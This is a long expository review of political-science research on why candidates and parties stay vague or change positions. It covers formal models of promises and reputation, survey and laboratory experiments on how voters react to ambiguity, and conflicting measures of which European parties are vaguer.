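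These beliefs can explain why supporters of higher taxes punish the switch. A tax rise can be scored as 1, no change as 0 and a cut as −1, with a voter's loss equal to the squared distance between the policy she wants and the one she gets. A voter who wants a rise then expects a loss of 0.68 from the candidate who switched (0.36 × 1 + 0.08 × 4) and at most 0.64 from the consistent one. A voter who wants no change expects a loss of 0.62 from the candidate who switched and at least 0.84 from the consistent one, so she should prefer the flip-flopper. Yet The Stanford Review reports that moderates also punish flip-floppers, though less severely than other voters do. Doubt about policy therefore doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, although moderates' beliefs could differ from the average.

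Doherty and colleagues also looked for doubt in another way. If people didn't believe Jones's new position, they should have cared less about whether they agreed with it. The researchers found no sign of this, but they note that an opposite effect could have hidden it, since agreement might also make people more forgiving.

Some evidence also suggests that motives matter. Earlier research cited in *Way She Moves* found that people consider politicians who change position less honest, less reliable and less competent. Robison argues that politicians can limit the damage by persuading people either that the new policy is right or that the change was principled. A change can also make a good impression. In a 1986 study by Lee and Carol Sigelman, acting out of character could make a fictional president seem more flexible and open-minded.

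In *Flip-Flopping, Primary Visibility and the Selection of Candidates* (Agranov 2012), voters use the primary and general-election campaigns to work out a candidate's real ideology, and they can do this better when the race is more visible. A voter in such a model has reason to look at the primary campaign even if she doesn't object to inconsistency itself.

### Senators' voting records

In *Flip-Flopping*, DeBacker (2008) measured how much changing position harms politicians, using the records of 357 US senators between 1947 and 1999. Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal pressure group, rates members of Congress each year from 0 (very conservative) to 100 (very liberal) based on 20 votes. DeBacker adjusted these ratings to make them comparable over time, then averaged them over each six-year term. Senators moved by an average of 6.6 points between terms, and only 1.9 percent of the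 observations were jumps of 20 points or more.

A 10-point change in position was associated with a loss of 1.1 to 3.7 percent of the vote, but this was not statistically significant. DeBacker then simulated senators' careers under several kinds of penalty and compared them with the real ones. Without a penalty, the simulated senators followed their voters exactly, whereas the real correlation between senators' and voters' positions was 0.54. A penalty proportional to the size of the move fitted the real careers best, and a fixed penalty for any move fitted worst, though still better than no penalty. DeBacker (2015), the published version of the study, reports significant electoral penalties.

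The kind of penalty for changing position affects how much a candidate can gain from silence. In the next table, each penalty is 0.16 for a move of 0.4. The figures show the largest penalty for vagueness at which a silent candidate still does as well as one who committed early and then made the best possible revision.

| Distance from early position to median | Squared penalty | Proportional penalty | Fixed penalty |
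|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

A candidate who is only slightly wrong does best by not moving if the penalty is proportional. If the penalty is fixed, a candidate who moves should go all the way to the median, so the benefit of staying silent is at most 0.16.

DeBacker links the fixed penalty to Kartik and McAfee's theory, reasoning that any change of position would show a lack of character. The fixed penalty's poor fit is therefore evidence against explaining flip-flop penalties by character alone, but it is weak evidence, because a senator's rating combines many votes and a famous reversal on one issue may hardly change it. Kartik and McAfee's model also covers a single election, and DeBacker had to extend it to repeated ones.

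A more serious problem with the estimates is that senators are simulated as caring only about staying in office, so only a penalty can stop them from following their voters. Real senators also have their own opinions. DeBacker cites a 1996 study by Steven Levitt, which found that senators gave their own ideology more weight than either their party or their constituents. A senator who ignores a shift in public opinion may be afraid of flip-flopping, or may disagree with the public.

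Politicians still change position despite these costs. *Consistency versus Responsiveness* compared repeated congressional votes on three economic policies between 2007 and 2010, and found that members changed position in response to their districts when voting on final passage. In *Keep your Enemies Closer*, Di Tella, Kotti and colleagues (2023) compared candidates whose opponents had narrowly qualified for the last round of an election with those whose opponents had narrowly missed out. They found that candidates moved towards the platforms of opponents who had qualified. A summary by the American Economic Association adds that French politicians shifted left or right to counter a particular opponent, while American politicians rarely did and mostly adjusted the complexity of their language.

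### Which promises voters believe

A politician can also change position after winning by breaking a promise. *Political Reputations and Campaign Promises* (Aragones, Palfrey and Postlewaite, 2007) examines how fear of losing their reputation limits what candidates can promise.

Two candidates compete in repeated elections. Policies run from −1 to 1, and the median voter is always at 0. Before each election, the right-wing candidate's ideal policy is drawn at random between 0 and 1 and the left-wing candidate's between −1 and 0, and everyone learns both. The candidates care only about policy. If a winner breaks a promise, voters never believe that candidate again and always expect him or her to carry out his or her current ideal policy.

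Suppose voters believe promises up to a distance d from a candidate's ideal. A winner who promised to go that far gains d by breaking the promise, but loses the advantage of being believed in future. That advantage is worth d − d² + d³/3 per election on average. If the candidate values each election at δ times the one before, the promise is credible when

d ≤ [δ / (1 − δ)] (d − d² + d³/3).

No promise is credible if δ is 0.5 or less. At δ = 0.6, candidates can credibly promise a position up to 0.38 away from their ideal, and at 0.7, up to 0.77 away. At 0.75 or above, they can credibly promise the median position, whatever their own views.

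For example, suppose δ is 0.7 and the candidates' ideals are −0.7 and 1. The right-wing candidate can credibly promise nothing further left than 0.23, so the left-wing candidate wins by promising −0.23. If voters believed no promises, the left-wing candidate would still win but would carry out −0.7.

Kumar (2025), in *Electoral Competition with Credible Promises and Strategic Voters*, considers voters who demand more than this by threatening to stop believing any winner who could credibly have offered a better policy. This makes a good reputation less valuable, because keeping it requires larger concessions, and the credible distance at δ = 0.7 falls from 0.77 to 0.65. Even so, the left-wing candidate must promise −0.05 instead of −0.23, so the median voter is better off. In other cases the median voter can be slightly worse off, but Kumar finds that voters gain on average.

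Promises are much less credible when voters have shorter memories. Kumar's equations for the original kind of voter imply that a candidate with δ = 0.7 can credibly move only 0.17 if voters withhold their trust for two elections, and 0.53 if they do so for four. Doherty and colleagues' finding that people judge old changes less harshly therefore matters for promises too. If voters are forgiving, a candidate can break a promise more safely, which gives voters less reason to believe it.

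Candidates in these models gain nothing from being vague. Voters know each candidate's ideal policy and expect a candidate who stays silent to carry it out if elected, so silence creates no uncertainty. Candidates can also make credible promises safely, because nothing can prevent the winner from keeping them.

Candidates have more reason to stay vague if events can force a winner to break a promise. Suppose office is worth 10 to a candidate and a precise promise raises the chance of winning from 50 to 55 percent, an expected gain of 0.5. If winners have to break such promises one time in five, a candidate who makes one has an 11 percent chance of winning and then losing his or her reputation. Staying vague is better if that reputation is worth more than about 4.5. The risk to reputation is smaller if voters accept that the winner had no choice.

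Precise promises can help a politician stay vague about her preferences. In *Partially Revealing Campaign Promises*, voters don't know candidates' preferences and try to infer them from their promises and actions in office. An incumbent keeps her promises so that voters remain unsure of her preferences, because she couldn't assemble a majority for re-election if they knew them.

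## How voters respond to vague candidates

Every explanation of vagueness depends partly on how voters react to it. Election results are a poor guide to this, because candidates choose when to be vague. Suppose vagueness would lower a candidate's support by ten points in half of all districts and have no effect in the other half. Candidates who know this will be vague only where it has no effect. A researcher who compares vague candidates with clear ones will then find no effect, although vagueness would lower support by five points on average if every candidate tried it.

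Voters can also seem to punish vagueness when they don't. Tomz and Van Houweling point out that people learn more about candidates they already like, for example by going to their rallies or following a primary. Suppose 50 out of 100 voters like a candidate's personality and vote for her, and the other 50 don't. Forty of her supporters learn where she stands on taxes, but only 10 of the other voters do. She gets 80 percent of the vote among people who know her position and 20 percent among people who don't, even though taxes affected nobody's vote.

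The survey studies that Tomz and Van Houweling review conflict. In 1986 Larry Bartels concluded that voters in the 1980 presidential election disliked uncertainty about candidates' positions, and that it could matter as much as disagreement with those positions. The survey had no question about how sure people were, so Bartels estimated their uncertainty from the kinds of people who couldn't place a candidate at all. Adam Berinsky and Jeffrey Lewis used a similar estimate in 2007 and concluded that most Americans neither punish nor reward uncertainty, in line with Campbell's earlier finding of no direct effect. Henry Brady and Stephen Ansolabehere found that Californians preferred candidates they knew more about, while Scott Morgenstern and Elizabeth Zechmeister found that many Mexicans would gamble on an untested opposition party. None of these studies distinguishes uncertainty caused by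 a candidate's vagueness from uncertainty caused by a voter's ignorance.

### Assigning vagueness at random

Tomz and Van Houweling avoided these problems by inventing the candidates. In August 2007 they surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,001 American adults. Participants first placed their own view on government services, such as health and education, on a seven-point scale from a large increase to a large decrease. They then chose between two candidates. One took a precise position, such as a medium increase. The other said only whether the government should increase or decrease services, not by how much. A diagram showed the precise candidate as a single point and the vague one as a bracket covering three points. In later pairs, the bracket covered the middle of the scale. Half of the participants saw candidates identified only by letters, and the other half saw a Democrat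 and a Republican.

The table shows how often people chose the vague candidate. It measures the distance to that candidate from the middle of the bracket.

| Position of the candidates | Letters only | Party labels |
|---|---|---|
| Precise candidate closer by four steps or more | 4% | 0% |
| Precise candidate closer by one step | 22% | 24% |
| Both candidates in the same place | 32% | 50% |
| Participant midway between the candidates | 64% | 62% |
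| Vague candidate closer by one step | 79% | 72% |
| Vague candidate closer by four steps or more | 94% | 98% |

Distance mattered much more than vagueness. Across all distances, the vague candidate won half the choices on average, with or without party labels.

The two kinds of tie are harder to explain. When the precise candidate stood at the centre of the vague candidate's range and neither had a party, 68 percent chose the precise one, as Shepsle's theorem predicts for risk-averse voters. When participants stood midway between the two, 64 percent chose the vague one. Yet the gamble can be the same in both cases. Suppose the precise candidate is two steps from a voter and the vague one might be one, two or three steps away. A voter who cares only about distance should make the same choice whether the candidates are on the same side of her or on opposite sides. The difference therefore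 can't be explained by risk-seeking, or by Callander and Wilson's model, in which voters compare the candidates' distances.

Tomz and Van Houweling suspect that vagueness looked like a fault when it was the only difference between the candidates. The participants also differed, because only people near the middle of the scale could hold a position between those of two candidates.

The experiment also compared choices made by the same person. Some participants saw two precise candidates, then the same two with one made vague. Without party labels, 39 people moved to the candidate who had become vague and 35 moved away, a net gain of 0.8 percentage points over 482 comparisons. With labels, the gain was 2.1 points. The first gain could easily be due to chance, and the margin of error for the second extends down to about zero. The experiment is therefore better evidence that moderate vagueness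 does little harm than that it wins votes. It also provides little evidence about candidates who reveal nothing at all, because even the vague ones usually indicated a direction.

### Why some people accept vagueness

At the end of the survey, participants said whether they liked taking risks, preferred to avoid them or had no preference. Most liked taking risks or had no preference. Those who preferred to avoid risks were about 9 percentage points less likely to choose a vague candidate without a party label. This supports the theories in which risk-averse voters punish vagueness and others don't. But the difference fell to 5 points when the candidates had party labels, and was no longer statistically significant. The question was also about risk in general, and people may feel differently about risks in politics.

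People who were extremely sure of their own position on government services were also about 9 points less likely to choose the vague candidate, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The result fits the model by Kartik, Van Weelden and Wolton, in which voters give politicians discretion because they don't know which policy will turn out best. Voters who are certain of the right policy have little reason to give them that discretion.

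Participants also guessed where a vague candidate would actually stand. They placed candidates from their own party 0.32 steps closer to themselves than the middle of the range. They placed candidates from the other party only 0.11 steps further away, a difference that could have been due to chance, and independents showed almost no bias.

This is better evidence for Jensen's theory of projection than the older surveys, because the candidates were imaginary and could not have persuaded anyone. But the guesses may be reasonable inferences rather than wishful thinking. A Democrat who knows that most Democrats share her views on spending can reasonably expect the same of a vague Democratic candidate, which is closer to Tolvanen's theory. However, she should then also expect a vague Republican to be further from her views than the middle of the range is, and people showed little sign of this.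 Jensen's theory has the same problem, since in it voters also exaggerate their distance from candidates they dislike.

The bias seems to have affected votes. Of the 14 people who had preferred the other party's candidate when both were precise, seven returned to their own party when its candidate became vague. Only one of the 100 people who had preferred their own party's candidate left. When the other party's candidate became vague, four people moved towards that candidate and four moved away. Vagueness thus helped candidates keep their own party's voters with no net loss among the other party's, but this result rests on 14 people and needs repeating.

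Some choices fit none of these explanations. When the precise candidate held exactly the participant's position, the vague one could at best be equally good, yet 25 percent of participants chose the vague candidate when party labels were absent and 40 percent did when they were present. Mistakes explain only part of this, since Tomz and Van Houweling had estimated in earlier research that people choose the wrong candidate by accident about 15 percent of the time. Tomz and Van Houweling suggest that some people saw the vague candidate as more flexible.

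### Known and unknown odds

In *Vote choice under certainty, risk, and uncertainty*, Tiemann (2025) repeated the experiment in Germany with 1,593 eligible voters and a general eleven-point left-right scale. The parties were called A and B, and a bar covering three points showed the vague party's position. The vague party received 49.5 percent of the choices. Of 793 people who saw the same two positions with and without the bar, about 84 percent made the same choice both times, 8 percent switched to the vague party and 7 percent switched away from it.

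The German results also showed no large difference between the two kinds of tie. About half of the participants chose the vague party when both parties took the same position, as did about half of those whose own position was midway between the parties. The large difference in the American experiment may therefore have come from its wording, its issue or the people who happened to face each kind of tie.

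Tiemann concludes that voters are indifferent to risk, but the participants may also have paid little attention to the width of a bar. About half of those whose own position exactly matched the precise party's still chose the vague one, as you would expect if they had picked at random.

A bar with three visible points is a simplified version of vagueness. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the possible outcomes and their odds, from uncertainty, where they don't. Tiemann argues that real voters usually face uncertainty, and tested this by showing written descriptions to four groups of about 400 people. Everyone read about one party with a clear position and a rival whose description varied by group. The first group read that the rival also had a clear position, the second that its position covered three points, the third that it avoided taking clear positions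 on issues, and the fourth that it was divided between quarrelling camps.

Voters tended to avoid the evasive party and the divided one. They may have disliked the unknown odds, as most people did in Daniel Ellsberg's experiments with gambles. But the descriptions also gave them reasons to think badly of these parties. Tiemann accepts that such descriptions affect how people judge a party apart from its policies, so the result supports theories about character as well as uncertainty.

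### Uncertainty about Brexit

Basu and Knowles (2018), in *The Clarity Incentive for Issue Engagement in Campaigns*, found that voters penalized uncertainty in a real political conflict. The Conservative Party had promised a referendum on Britain's membership of the European Union if it won the 2015 election, but few people expected it to win a majority. After it did, the share of people who called the EU the most important issue facing the country rose from 0.7 percent just before the election to 9.5 percent a year later.

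Basu and Knowles used a panel survey that had been asking the same people about politics since 2014. They analysed answers from 7,237 respondents, who said how likely they were ever to vote for Labour, the Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats, and where they thought each party stood on the EU. Before the election, respondents rated their chance of voting for a party 0.08 points lower on a ten-point scale when they couldn't place it on the EU, a difference that could have been chance. After the election, the difference was 0.22 points and statistically significant. The estimates compare each person's answers over time, so lasting loyalty to one party can't explain them.

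Basu and Knowles conclude that voters punish uncertainty most on issues they care about. However, if the two estimates were independent, the increase of about 0.14 points would have a standard error of about 0.07, so the increase would be only borderline statistically significant. People may also have learned a party's position because they began to like the party during the referendum campaign.

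The timing also gives the argument some support. People who expected Leave to win the referendum had more reason to take the issue seriously, and they showed a clear penalty immediately after the 2015 election. Among people who expected Remain to win, the penalty became statistically significant only during the referendum campaign. However, those who expected Leave to win had already shown a significant penalty in early 2014, when a referendum still seemed unlikely.

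Basu and Knowles point out that none of this contradicts the finding that a range of positions does little harm. Everybody in the American and German experiments saw the range, whereas a British voter who couldn't place Labour on the EU might have found its position vague or might never have heard it. If voters haven't heard a party's position, the party can help itself by talking about the issue more often, even if most people disagree with it, because the minority who agree need to know that it is on their side.

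### A laboratory election

Survey experiments show how voters react to vague candidates but not whether candidates would choose to be vague. Tolvanen, Tremewan and Wagner studied both in *Ambiguous platforms and correlated preferences*, an experiment with 400 participants in Vienna, 160 as candidates and 240 as voters.

Each election had 15 voters, six of them in the centre. A hidden draw determined whether the other nine were split seven on the left and two on the right, or the reverse. The candidates' preferences came from the same draw, so a voter's own preference was some evidence about the candidates' preferences, as in Tolvanen's theory. Candidates could promise left, centre or right, or leave open whether they would choose left or right. Participants saw colours instead of these labels. Voters on the left and right earned 15 points if their favourite policy won, 8 for the centre and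 5 for the opposite side.

In half of the sessions, nobody knew either candidate's preference. In the other half, everyone knew that one candidate was a centrist who would promise the centre. The theory predicts that candidates will be vaguer against such an opponent, who beats anyone with a clear left or right platform.

After 20 rounds, the participants took two tests. One measured whether they understood that draws from the same source are correlated, and about a quarter did. The other was a game won by whoever guessed closest to two thirds of the average guess, which requires thinking about what other people will do. About 45 percent showed at least some strategic reasoning.

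| Share choosing vagueness | Neither candidate known | Known centrist |
|---|---|---|
| Left and right candidates | 29% | 28% |
| Those who understood correlation | 30% | 46% |
| Left and right voters, if the rival promised the centre | 54% | 63% |
| Those who reasoned strategically | 51% | 73% |

Overall, candidates were no vaguer when they faced a known centrist. Those who understood correlation were vaguer, as the theory predicts, but only 20 percent of the others chose a vague platform against one. Most left and right candidates promised their own side's policy even when it was bound to lose.

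Vague candidates would rarely have won, even though voters' support for them looks high. The six centrist voters had no reason to vote for a vague candidate, so that candidate needed eight of the other nine votes. If each of those nine voters independently had a 63 percent chance of supporting the vague candidate, that candidate would beat a centrist candidate about one time in ten. At 73 percent, the figure for strategic voters, the vague candidate would win about one time in four.

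The payoffs also made this an easy test of the theory. An even chance of 15 or 5 points averages 10 points, more than the 8 from the centre, so even a voter who ignored what her own preference revealed had a reason to choose the vague candidate. Taking that information into account only raises the average to about 11.5.

This may be why understanding correlation made no clear difference to how people voted. Tolvanen, Tremewan and Wagner suggest another explanation, that people overestimated how many others shared their preferences. This is close to Jensen's idea of projection. The experiment confirms that many people will vote for a vague candidate when the gamble is attractive, which fits equally well with Asako's risk-seeking voters and Aragones and Postlewaite's voters with intense preferences. A stricter test of Tolvanen's theory would set the payoff for the centre at 11 points. Voters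 would then prefer the centre to an even gamble, and would have a reason to choose the vague candidate only if they drew the inference the theory depends on.

### Who benefits from a vague message

*Do voters prefer clear party positions over ambiguous ones?* (2023) suggests that an average effect near zero could reflect some voters liking vagueness and others disliking it, rather than nobody caring about it. Participants rated parties whose positions on nuclear power, social housing and the economy varied in vagueness and consistency. People who agreed with a party liked it less when it was vague, while people who disagreed with it liked it much less when it was precise. Inconsistent positions generally lowered a party's ratings.

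Unless a party can target its messages, as in Titova's model, it can't be precise with people who agree with it and vague with everyone else. Suppose precision raises its rating by one point among people who agree and lowers it by two points among people who don't. Precision then improves the average rating only if more than two thirds of the public agree. This would explain why Campbell found that winning candidates were vague about their unpopular positions. People who disagreed with a party gave it some benefit of the doubt when it was vague, as Szembrot's theory of partly naive voters would predict. This is evidence against complete unravelling, in which voters assume the worst about anyone who conceals a view.

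Voters' response to vagueness also depends on the alternatives. Tiemann describes an experiment, published by Nasr in 2023, in which 22,000 participants from fourteen European countries read statements on European integration in the parties' own voice. Vague and ambivalent statements worked better than flip-flops or purely negative messages. Vagueness helped a party when no rival offered a popular policy, but hurt it when a rival explicitly agreed with the voter. Simas's finding that vagueness about healthcare hurt Kamala Harris relative to Elizabeth Warren may be an example of the latter, if the voters who turned away from Harris liked Warren's plan.

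*Clear as black and white* reports an experiment with a national sample of voters who weren't black. Vague statements increased support for white male candidates but not for black male candidates. The proposed explanation is that these voters readily projected their own opinions onto white candidates but were less willing to do so for black ones. This supports Jensen's view that projection depends on how voters feel about a candidate. Attitudes to risk don't easily explain the result, because they should be the same whoever is speaking. Barack Obama was vague on some issues and won in 2008, but this doesn't refute the finding, because he might have won by more with clearer positions.

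Voters may also infer a candidate's policies from rhetoric that mentions none. Dolan (2025), in *Populist appeals often signal ideology, even when no policies are mentioned*, describes research in which people did this with populist language about the people and corrupt elites. A candidate who attacks elites without announcing a policy may therefore seem less risky to voters than one who says nothing.

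According to the University of Mannheim's *Ambiguity of political parties*, voters tend to recognise silence and internal contradictions as ambiguity, but often miss empty phrases such as "We need to address the issue." An example of silence is the German party AfD in its early years, when it concentrated on migration and largely avoided social policy. If voters don't notice that a phrase is vague, they can't take it as a sign of bad character. In the American experiment, by contrast, the description stated outright that the candidate hadn't said how much services should change.

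### Honesty and trust

That experiment was not designed to measure a penalty for bad character. Tomz and Van Houweling asked people which candidate they preferred "on this issue", to keep them from speculating about other topics, and described vagueness in neutral language. Opponents in real campaigns are less neutral. In the 1984 Democratic primaries, Gary Hart benefited from being vague until Walter Mondale asked in a televised debate, "Where's the beef?" Candidates can also present vagueness as a virtue. In 2007 Hillary Clinton refused to say whether she would raise the cap on payroll taxes, saying she shouldn't start negotiating before a bipartisan process had begun.

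More direct evidence on honesty comes from the 2010 elections to the US House of Representatives. Cahill and Stone (2018), in *Candidates in the upcoming 2018 US House election…*, measured ambiguity by how much political experts disagreed about where a candidate stood between liberal and conservative. Voters rated candidates who were more ambiguous than their opponents lower on honesty and integrity, and were less likely to vote for them. The predicted chance of a vote for the Republican was about four percentage points lower for Republicans who were the most ambiguous relative to their opponents than for those who were the clearest.

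This is consistent with voters taking vagueness as a sign that a candidate lacks character. But experts may disagree about a little-known candidate who has taken clear positions, and little-known candidates may also be less experienced or run weaker campaigns. The study can't separate these explanations because ambiguity was not randomly assigned.

Cahill and Stone mention Conor Lamb, a Democrat who may have gained from vagueness. In 2018 he narrowly won a special election in a Pennsylvania district that Republican presidential candidates had carried by more than 20 points. News organisations often criticised him for avoiding clear positions and being inconsistent on subjects such as guns and abortion. A clear Democratic position would probably have put off many of the district's voters, so vagueness could still have been the better choice even if it made him seem less honest.

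People's trust also affects whether they notice evasion. The Psychologist describes an experiment in which participants watched a politician whose party wasn't stated dodge questions. Strong Republicans were less likely than others to notice an outright refusal to answer, but committed Republicans and Democrats were better than unaligned people at noticing a change of subject. Noticing a dodge appeared to affect how much people trusted the politician, but people may also overlook dodges by politicians they already trust. If so, comparing trust between those who noticed and those who didn't would exaggerate how much noticing a dodge reduces trust.

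Even if vagueness looks dishonest, a clear position may not always look honest. In Kartik and McAfee's model, voters are more confident of a candidate's character the further the platform is from the median. By contrast, Texas A&M's *Politicians need to project sincerity* (2025) reports that extreme positions reduced trust. But trust is broader than sincerity, and a voter may not trust an extremist with power precisely because the voter is sure he is sincere. The same research found that voters appear to respect politicians who talk in terms of right and wrong. This supports the idea that voters value conviction, but moral language is easy to imitate, so a strategic candidate could use it without giving up a popular platform.

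### Reactions after the election

Vagueness might also help candidates after they take office if, as Ntounias, Schneider and Thomson argue, voters are unlikely to see a vague promise as broken. *Do voters prefer clear party positions over ambiguous ones?* partly supports this. Participants generally rated each party lower after learning what it decided in office, whatever the decision was, but the drop was somewhat smaller if the party had been ambiguous earlier.

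Elizabeth Simas, John Barry Ryan and a colleague tested the same idea in two survey experiments, one with a national sample. According to UC Davis' *UCD Political Science alumni featured in The Journal of Politics*, earlier experiments had examined whether vague statements broaden a candidate's appeal, but not whether they leave more room to take a different position in office. The results went against the conventional view that vague statements leave more room. One possible reason is projection. A supporter who hears her own opinion in a vague statement may feel betrayed when the winner does something else, even though the winner never promised what she expected.

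## Which candidates and parties are vague, and on what

Political scientists have used surveys, manifestos, campaign websites and social media posts to measure how vague real politicians are. Most of this work concerns European parties. The results depend so heavily on the measure that researchers disagree about whether centrist or extreme parties are vaguer.

### Measures of vagueness

Many studies ask people to place a party on a scale and treat the spread of their answers as vagueness. Campbell did this with voters, and others have done it with political experts, who are less likely to disagree simply because they weren't paying attention. But Bräuninger and Giger (2018) point out in *Strategic Ambiguity of Party Positions in Multi-Party Competition* that experts may still disagree for other reasons. Some may be thinking of different factions within a party, and some may know little about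 a minor party.

The Chapel Hill Expert Survey, which collects experts' judgements of parties across Europe, began in 2017 to ask directly how blurry each party's position was, on a scale from 0 to 10. *Ideological Ambiguity and Political Spectrum* (Galindo-Silva, 2024) compares these ratings with how widely the experts' placements of each party varied. The two measures are correlated on economic issues (0.5) but almost unrelated on social values (0.14).

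Bräuninger and Giger measured vagueness from manifestos instead, with a method called Wordscores. It starts with manifestos whose positions researchers already know, and gives each word a score that depends on which parties use it. For example, on a left-right scale from 1 to 10, "solidarity" might score 2, "deregulation" 8, and "future", which every party uses, 5. The average score of the words in a new manifesto is the party's position, and the standard deviation of those scores is its ambiguity. If a manifesto used only "solidarity" and "deregulation", in equal numbers, its position would be 5 and its ambiguity 3.

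This method detects parties that send left-wing and right-wing signals at once. But a party with precise left-wing plans for welfare and precise right-wing plans for immigration would also score high. A manifesto with nothing but talk of the "future" would score 0, so the method would misclassify an empty text as a clear centrist one.

Longer manifestos also tend to score as less ambiguous. In Bräuninger and Giger's data, measured ambiguity is about 29 percent lower when a manifesto is twice as long. A standard error falls by the same amount when a sample doubles, so the scores may be closer to standard errors, which measure how precisely researchers know the average, than to standard deviations, which measure how much the words differ. Bräuninger and Giger control for length, so their comparisons between parties could still be sound, but a simple ranking of manifestos by ambiguity might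 mostly reflect their length.

A slower method is to read each statement and judge how precise it is. Milita, Ryan and Simas did this in 2014 for candidates' website statements on two topics. A reader can tell "we will raise the top rate to 45 percent" from "we will make taxes fair", and can record when a candidate says nothing about a topic, which Wordscores misses. However, readers have to decide what counts as precise. A promise to cut hospital waiting times to 18 weeks sets an exact target but doesn't specify how the party would reach it.

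*Clear Messages, Ambiguous Audiences* (Sharma and Bhatt, 2026) measures how much readers disagree about a message, using 5,000 Twitter and Facebook posts by 505 members of the US Congress from 2013 and 2014. Coders judged each post's purpose, whether it was partisan, and whether it addressed the whole nation or the politician's own constituents. On average, more than 99 percent of coders chose the most common answer. The main exception was posts about constituency matters, where agreement about the audience was 1.8 percentage points lower than for attacks on opponents.

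The high agreement is mostly an artefact, because only 159 of the 5,000 posts were judged by more than one coder and a post with a single coder counts as perfect agreement. All the disagreement must come from those 159 posts, so agreement about their audience averaged only about 85 percent. As few as seven of the 152 constituency posts could account for that category's lower score. The study also measures doubt about whom a politician is addressing, not about what the politician would do. A post about new funding for a local bridge could count as ambiguous even if everyone understands what it says.

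### Whether extreme or centrist parties are vaguer

Bräuninger and Giger expect extreme parties to be vaguer, because their leaders have to please two groups who want different things. Voters determine the party's vote share, and party members decide whether the leader keeps the job. Voters in the model dislike risk, so a leader who cared only about the election would announce a precise position in the centre. But members already believe the leader's position is close to theirs, and a vague platform lets them keep believing it.

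For example, suppose the decisive member's ideal point is 8 on a ten-point scale, and she expects the leader to stand somewhere between 7 and 9. If the leader announces 6.5, her squared loss is 2.25. If the leader announces "between 5 and 8", she combines this with what she already believed and expects a policy between 7 and 8, so her average loss is only 0.33. Ordinary voters have no such prior expectations, so both platforms lead them to expect 6.5 on average. The vague one adds 0.75 to each voter's average loss, so the leader gives up some votes to keep the member's support.

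To test the model, Bräuninger and Giger analysed 321 party manifestos from 14 Western European countries in the 1980s and 1990s. They used surveys to measure where each party's supporters stood. Manifestos were usually much more moderate than supporters. A party whose supporters were three points from the average voter typically had a manifesto only about one point away.

Extreme manifestos were also more ambiguous. In the simplest version of the analysis, manifestos were least ambiguous at a position of about 5.2. Those two points away were about 14 percent more ambiguous, and those three points away about 33 percent more, though adding more controls roughly halves these differences. When Bräuninger and Giger generated random texts from the same words, the pattern did not appear in any of 100 trials, so it isn't just a product of the scale. But half of all manifestos lie between 4.7 and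 5.9, where the predicted difference in ambiguity is less than 2 percent, so the result depends on the parties nearer the ends of the scale.

The test is also indirect. Bräuninger and Giger could not observe which position would win each party the most votes, so they tested whether extreme parties are vaguer rather than whether parties are vaguer when their members and voters disagree. An extreme party might be vague for another reason, such as wanting to hide an unpopular aim.

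Galindo-Silva finds the opposite pattern in expert ratings of 202 European parties in 2017 and 2019. For each point closer to the centre, a party's blur rating is 0.81 points higher on economic issues and 0.98 points higher on social values, so a party at 5 would score three or four points higher than a party at 1. The pattern also appears when Galindo-Silva compares the same party in the two surveys.

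The survey method could explain part of this. If half the experts place a party at 2 and half at 8, its average position is 5, so a blurry party looks centrist. Galindo-Silva tries to remove this bias by using a party's position in earlier surveys to predict its current one. But a party that has been blurry for years would have looked centrist in the earlier surveys too.

| Study | Measure | Parties | Which are vaguer |
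|---|---|---|---|
| Bräuninger and Giger | Spread of word scores | 321 manifestos, 14 countries | Extreme parties |
| Lo, Proksch and Slapin | Word-based estimate of clarity | 74 parties, four countries | Centrist parties |
| Galindo-Silva | Expert ratings of blur | 202 parties across Europe | Centrist parties |

Differences between the measures may explain some of the conflict. Empty phrases can make a centrist party score as clear on Wordscores even though experts find it vague. But this can't be the whole explanation, because James Lo, Sven-Oliver Proksch and Jonathan Slapin also used manifestos in their 2016 study and reached the same conclusion as Galindo-Silva. Bräuninger and Giger themselves cite a 2014 study by Lawrence Ezrow, Jonathan Homola and Margit Tavits, which found that voters can place extreme parties more easily than centrist ones. On balance, the evidence suggests that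 centrist parties are vaguer, though less strongly than the expert ratings alone do.

### Why centrists might be vaguer

Galindo-Silva explains the pattern by extending Glazer's 1990 model. A centrist party and an extreme one compete without knowing what the median voter wants. Suppose a party that announces a precise policy faces five equally likely outcomes: it hits her ideal point, misses by 1 on either side, or misses by 1.1 on either side. If the centrist party stays vague, she considers the same five outcomes equally likely, so her average squared loss is 0.88. A precise rival that misses gives her a loss of at least 1, so the vague centrist wins unless the rival hits her ideal point, which is 80 percent of the time.

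An extreme party can't use this strategy, because voters expect its vagueness to hide more extreme policies. If it were vague, it would always lose to the vague centrist, so it takes a precise position and wins 20 percent of the time. The centrist's advantage disappears if its furthest possible policy is more than about 1.22 from the median. The average loss from vagueness then exceeds 1, so a precise rival who misses the median by 1 also wins, and both parties choose to be precise.

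The model depends on the strong assumption that the vague party's possible policies are centred on whatever the median voter wants, even though the party doesn't know what that is. Without it, a party could replace its vague platform with the average policy and lose no votes, as long as voters dislike risk. The assumption is more plausible if the party will learn what voters want before it has to act.

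As evidence, Galindo-Silva looks at countries where economic growth has recently been volatile, on the theory that voters there see extreme parties as especially risky. In those countries, the link between centrism and blurriness on economic issues was stronger for parties outside government. It was not clearly stronger when all parties were included, or on social values. In the data, every party except the one with the most seats also counts as outside government, which misclassifies junior coalition members.

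### Secondary issues and divided voters

A party may also be clear on one issue and vague on another. Jan Rovny proposed in 2012 that parties emphasise the issues on which they hold extreme positions and blur the rest. According to Galindo-Silva, Rovny supported this with 2006 data on more than 100 parties in 14 countries. In *Where do Radical Right Parties Stand* (2013), Rovny applies the idea to radical right parties and questions whether placing them on an economic scale is useful at all.

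The 2006 result held up poorly when Galindo-Silva repeated the analysis with more years of data and compared parties within the same country and year. The direct ratings of blurriness no longer supported it. The spread of expert placements gave a similar result to Rovny's for social values, but it was not statistically significant overall. Galindo-Silva also found that blurry centrists mostly weren't specialists in some other issue, since parties in the centre on economics were also near the centre on 15 of 18 other issues. Rovny's theory may therefore describe a few specialised parties without explaining why centrists in general are vague.

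Han (2018), in *Beclouding Party Position as an Electoral Strategy*, finds that when voters in Western Europe are polarised on an issue, parties take clearer positions if it is one of their main issues and vaguer ones if it is secondary. A green party, for instance, would become clearer about the environment as voters polarised on it, but vaguer about taxes if voters split over those. This makes sense if the party's supporters chose it for its environmental policy and disagree about taxes.

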